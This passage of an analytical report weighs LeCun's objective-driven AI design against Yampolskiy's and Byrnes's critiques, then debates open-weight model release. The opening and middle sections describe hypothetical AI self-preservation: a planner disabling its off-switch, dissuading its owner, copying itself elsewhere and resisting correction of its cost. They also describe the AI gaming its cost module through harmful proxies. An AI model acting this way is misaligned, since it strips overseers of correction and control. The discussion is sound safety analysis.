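The argument behind that sentence is instrumental convergence, which the coffee robot can illustrate. Suppose the robot succeeds 99% of the time if it stays on, but has a 10% chance of being switched off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds about 89% of the time. If it can disable the switch without hurting the task, it succeeds 99% of the time. A planner whose only goal is to get coffee will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to fear being turned off. Much the same reasoning applies to gathering resources and to stopping people from changing its goal, since both help with almost any task.

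LeCun's remark about human intelligence doesn't answer this, because the robot needs no desire to dominate. His point about safeguards is a better reply. If the builders add a large enough penalty for touching the switch, the robot's best plan is to leave it alone. Instrumental convergence therefore describes what a planner will tend to do without such a penalty, and good design could change it. LeCun says such safeguards are obvious, and this one may be, but it isn't obvious how the builders would also cover every less direct method, such as talking the owner out of pressing the switch or running a copy elsewhere.

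### What goes into the cost module

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on this problem, argues that LeCun has not shown how to write the costs that would keep such a machine under control. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he quotes everything specific the 2022 paper says about the *intrinsic cost*, the hard-wired part of the cost module. LeCun suggested that it might include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity. For example, a robot might have a high cost when its battery is low.

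Byrnes argues that these costs would encourage the behaviour LeCun says nobody needs to build in. A robot that must avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own electricity, in case people decline to recharge it. He thinks removing hunger and pain wouldn't be enough, because useful aims such as designing a better solar cell have the same effect, and the system may need curiosity to learn.

LeCun also proposed social drives, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tried to work out how to build them. People could rate video frames from 1 to 10 for joy, pain, praise and human company, and a neural network could learn to reproduce their ratings. The builders would then freeze that network inside the cost module. Byrnes objects that a machine could score highly by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also find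 that the network wrongly gives a high rating to a video with odd textures.

Freezing the network would stop its standards from drifting, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. One part of the cost module also continues to learn. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes a trainable *critic* that estimates future values of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes argues that these estimates could be badly wrong for plans unlike any the critic has learned from, and that the search for low-cost plans would tend to find those errors.

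Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind, so the failure of his version doesn't prove that every version would fail. Some guardrails are also much easier to specify than kindness. Limiting the force of a robot arm, for example, doesn't require measuring human joy. Byrnes's objection is strongest against a system with enough freedom to do scientific research, because a short list of physical limits would still allow most dangerous plans.

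LeCun is not known to have answered Byrnes. In the Harvard slides, he still includes curiosity but doesn't repeat the suggestions about hunger and pain, and he lists learning the cost module as an unsolved problem. For alignment in general, he proposes "trial and error" and testing in sandboxes. He compares the task to lawmaking, which he describes as designing objectives for people and for "superhuman entities".

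LeCun's reliance on trial and error fits badly with his 2022 paper's requirement that the intrinsic cost be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside intervention can change it. If the first version is wrong, people would have to replace the module or the whole machine. A planner that minimises the old cost would have a reason to prevent that, unless the cost itself favoured accepting correction. LeCun could test early versions in machines too weak to resist, but he would still need to get the cost right before building stronger ones.

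It is unclear whether Yampolskiy has ever responded to objective-driven AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* appeared a year before LeCun published the design. Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments bear on it, though the application here is this report's. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had seen nobody formalise human values beyond phrases such as "make it good" or "something they don't regret". A cost module would need to turn such phrases into numbers before the system acts.

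Yampolskiy also said that people would disagree about what to program into AI, even if they knew how. Two religions, for example, may claim the same holy site and refuse to compromise. He proposes giving every person a separate virtual universe, so that each system has to satisfy only one person. LeCun's comparison with lawmaking offers a less drastic answer, since people with different values live under common laws. However, courts can interpret a vague law after something goes wrong. LeCun wants people to share guardrails while different groups adapt their own systems, but he doesn't say in his slides who would settle a dispute over the guardrails.

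Yampolskiy compares proving an intelligent agent safe in new surroundings to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone. By this reasoning, a successful sandbox test of LeCun's design would cover only the situations the testers tried. The design would still be easier to test than a language model, because engineers would know where the cost module is and could test it separately on imagined states. But they would also need to know whether the world model represents those states correctly.

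### What AMI Labs has shown so far

AMI Labs says on its website that it is building systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails". It lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses, but describes no test of the guardrails. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding.

Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

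LeCun has continued to publish his research. *Einstein World Models* (2026) cites two papers that he co-wrote, one on LeWorldModel, which learns from pixels, and one on Causal-JEPA, which learns about objects by intervening on them. Both concern how to learn a world model, not how to keep guardrails from failing. It is unclear whether they are AMI's work or LeCun's academic research.

There is better evidence that the planning method works. *GURU* cites a 2025 experiment in which a JEPA video model planned actions for real robots without further training for the task. It also cites proofs that a certain kind of world model can recover a system's hidden variables if the system's rules stay the same and random noise is only added to its behaviour. People change their behaviour in response to a machine, so a world that includes them may not meet the first condition. Tech Times reported in June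 that new papers from LeCun's circle showed current models "stay brittle".

AMI Labs does not appear to have published a test of the safety claim itself. A useful test would give its planner unfamiliar situations in which the plan that best meets the task objective breaks a guardrail, then compare the harm the world model predicted with the harm the system caused.

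## Whether powerful models should be released openly

In the October 2023 post that Fridman read to Yampolskiy, LeCun also recommended open research and open source as the best way to understand and reduce AI's risks.

Open research means publishing methods and results so other scientists can check them. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and pass on. The developers of an open-weight model publish its parameters but often keep back the training data, and nobody can find a fault by reading through billions of parameters. When volunteers find a bug in a program, they can rewrite the faulty line and release an update. Fixing a fault in a model usually takes more training, and the copies people have already downloaded don't change.

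Both men switch between these meanings. Yampolskiy praised open-source software and then warned of "open source weapons", by which he meant models. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, LeCun predicted that open AI will displace proprietary AI just as open-source software displaced proprietary internet servers in the early 2000s. That history suggests open models could win the market, but it offers little evidence about whether they are safe to release.

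### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun's evidence that openness reduces risk is fairly thin. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that people had downloaded Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, millions of times and that thousands had suggested improvements. Improvements do not necessarily make a model safer, though outside researchers with the weights can study its internals and repeat each other's tests.

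LeCun worries more about the concentration of power in proprietary AI, which he called "a much bigger danger than everything else" in the same interview. He expects AI assistants to handle nearly everything people read and look up. He argued that no assistant can be unbiased, because people disagree about what bias is, so a democracy needs many assistants for the same reason it needs many newspapers. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many could adapt an open one. He mentioned a project to make Llama 2 work in India's 22 official languages, and another to bring medical information to people in Senegal in their own languages.

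In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models (Lambert and Xu, 2026, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*). *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that LeCun compared the decision to banning the printing press. Yampolskiy, apparently referring to the same decision, said on The Great Simplification that the government's ban on "a few models" was a positive sign. If the models had been released openly, the order could not have taken back weights that foreigners had already downloaded, which would reassure LeCun and alarm Yampolskiy.

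LeCun also accuses Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", as French Tech Journal reported. The evidence is mixed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) contradicts the charge as stated. But Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that when Nvidia organised an open letter defending such models, OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick argues that Anthropic would still ban whatever makes open models good. Either way, the charge is about protecting a business, so it does not apply to Yampolskiy, who has no model to protect.

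### Project Tapestry

LeCun now argues that open weights are not enough. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," he says in *Project Tapestry* (2026). The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition, launched Tapestry in April 2026 with LeCun as chief science adviser. Each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. The project merges these into a better base model, from which each partner can build a version it owns.

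In September the AI Alliance published results from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The method worked, but merging half as often for the same total training made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.

Another finding was that further training on culturally grounded material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. This matters more for the newspaper argument because, if it holds up, a country could own an assistant that gives survey answers reflecting local values but otherwise behaves much like other assistants. This was one early experiment, and Tapestry is now working on the problem. It plans to have a small base model by the end of 2026 and does not plan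 to attempt a frontier model before summer 2027, so for now it offers little competition to the large companies.

### From tools to agents

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy partly agreed with LeCun's defence of open source. "Historically, he's completely right," he said, because a community tests and debugs open software. But he argued that AI is changing from tools to agents, and that releasing it openly now means giving weapons to psychopaths. He asked whether anyone would want to open-source nuclear or biological weapons.

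Later in the interview, he explained that a tool does neither good nor harm until somebody uses it, whereas an agent makes its own decisions, as a pit bull can decide to attack. Fridman doubted that companies were investing in systems that really make decisions without a human. His doubt was reasonable in 2024 but is much harder to justify after the Hugging Face break-in.

Yampolskiy's answer contains two arguments. The first, about a psychopath with a weapon, concerns a person misusing a tool, a danger that exists even if AI never becomes an agent. The second concerns an agent that nobody controls, which is dangerous even if everyone who downloads it means well. He put the second argument more clearly in The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, recorded after the break-in. He said that a printer driver will improve if many people examine it, but that sharing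 an agent people neither understand nor control "makes it less safe for all of us".

Yampolskiy's opponent there, Emad Mostaque, had released the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Mostaque described his current open project as a set of narrow tools for fields such as medicine and law, Yampolskiy replied, "God bless you." He evidently does not object to openness itself.

Yampolskiy also thought it made little sense for Mostaque to put p(doom) at 50% and still favour open models. He mentioned LeCun in passing as someone whose estimate is close to 1%, and seemed to exempt him from a similar charge of inconsistency against people who fear doom but keep building more capable systems. No other mention of LeCun by Yampolskiy since 2024 has surfaced.

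LeCun's reply to the tools argument has to be inferred from what he has said on other occasions. At VivaTech he compared language models to the printing press, because he thinks they spread knowledge but don't create it. That comparison would not apply to the machines he wants to build, which are meant to plan and act, so if AMI Labs succeeds, he will need a different argument for releasing its models.

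### Whether gradual release is safer

Fridman objected that AI improves step by step, unlike nuclear weapons, which either exist or don't. He argued that open release therefore lets many people study how systems fail while the failures are still small. Yampolskiy answered that this sets "a very wrong precedent", because developers release models one, two and three, nothing bad happens, and so they release model four.

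Fridman said that no one has to keep following a precedent, and that the first dramatic sign of danger would bring regulation. Yampolskiy doubted this, for the reason he gives in his vaccine argument.

He is right that a few harmless releases prove little. After three of them, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few trials, would still put the chance of harm from the fourth model at one in five. The rule also assumes that all four models are alike, but the fourth is more capable, so the earlier releases are even weaker evidence that it is safe.

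But the precedent argument is also a prediction about how developers behave, and Meta is a counterexample. It released Llama 2 openly but has since "clammed up", according to French Tech Journal. Open release continued despite Meta's change of mind, however, with Chinese laboratories taking over as the leading publishers of open models.

When Fridman said that people could anticipate the dangers of the next model, Yampolskiy replied that a new system may be like a child, not very capable when developers test it but able to learn more afterwards. He was not talking about open release, but the point applies especially there, since anyone who has the weights can continue training the model.

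### What changes once the weights are out

A company that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but it cannot undo a release. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that once a model's weights are released, nobody can monitor how people use them and nobody can take them back (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Users can also retrain an open model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

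LeCun accepts that there must be limits. He told Fridman that open systems built on his objective-driven design could carry a minimum set of guardrails, to which each community would add its own. But these guardrails are part of the software. He can prevent the system from changing them as it learns, but someone with a copy of the files could delete them. His design therefore protects people much better against the system's own behavior than against misuse by its owner.

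LeCun also said that many doomers are doomers because they don't think people are fundamentally good. The safety of open release depends on the worst users as well as the typical ones. If a million people download a model and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wanting to use it for mass harm, the chance that at least one wants to is about 63%. This calculation leaves out whether that person could succeed and how many of the others would use the same model for defence. Closed services have malicious users too, but the provider can watch for them and cut them off.

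LeCun has a serious argument about defence. He argued in his UN speech that a system able to find weaknesses in other people's computers can also help its owner fix their own. According to Mostaque, something like this happened at Hugging Face, which used a model called GLM to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the leading closed models had restricted cyber abilities. This is one case, told by an advocate of open models, but it shows how a restriction meant to stop attackers can also hinder their victims.

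The attack came from a company that keeps its best models closed. If LeCun was right when he told Forlini that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity, those labs are poorly suited to guarding dangerous models. Keeping models closed also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the labs guard them, because outsiders can test a closed model only on the developer's terms.

### Evidence from 2026

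The best open models trail the best closed ones by months. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, judged K3 about level with the best public models of the first quarter. That implies a lag of roughly four to six months, though K3 matched the newest American models on some benchmarks. In December the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

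With a lag of this size, keeping a model closed mostly delays the spread of its abilities rather than preventing it. But a few months could matter a great deal if defenders used them to fix the weaknesses found with the closed model. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released.

LeCun has long argued that a lack of instructions is not what stops people from making biological weapons. He told Fridman that even with precise instructions for building a rocket engine, a team of 50 experienced engineers would blow up a dozen before one worked. In his view, a language model adds little to what people can already find with a search engine and a library.

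*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that fits this view. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a set of core biology tasks. But a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and it did not include trained biologists, who may be better able to use the help. The models are also more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, but much weaker evidence about what is safe to release now.

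### Who would hold the power

Yampolskiy treats openness as a secondary question. He told The Great Simplification in September 2026 that "it doesn't matter who builds it," because a superintelligence would be uncontrolled whether it came from the United States, China or any company. On that view, publishing a model's weights increases the number of places where a disaster could start, but keeping them secret would not prevent one in the long run.

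The host, Nate Hagens, asked what would happen if a few people did control such a system and, through it, everyone else. Yampolskiy answered that life "could be quite nice for you", because the rulers would not need anyone's labour but would still want an audience for their wealth and their posts. He was at least half joking, and Hagens was unconvinced. Nothing in the answer would stop the rulers from mistreating an audience that had no vote.

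In an April interview transcribed by Singju Post, Yampolskiy conceded that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over the company's systems "could be problematic", but called superhuman AI the bigger problem. He may be right that it is bigger, but LeCun's fear doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a few companies could shape what people read through assistants they fully control. Yampolskiy's argument that control is impossible doesn't apply to those systems, and he has given no clear answer on who should own them.

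Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with the United States and China putting pressure on the top laboratories. Such a ban is easier to enforce while only a handful of organisations can train these systems. Each open release of near-frontier weights gives more groups a starting point, and the enforcers would have to watch them too.
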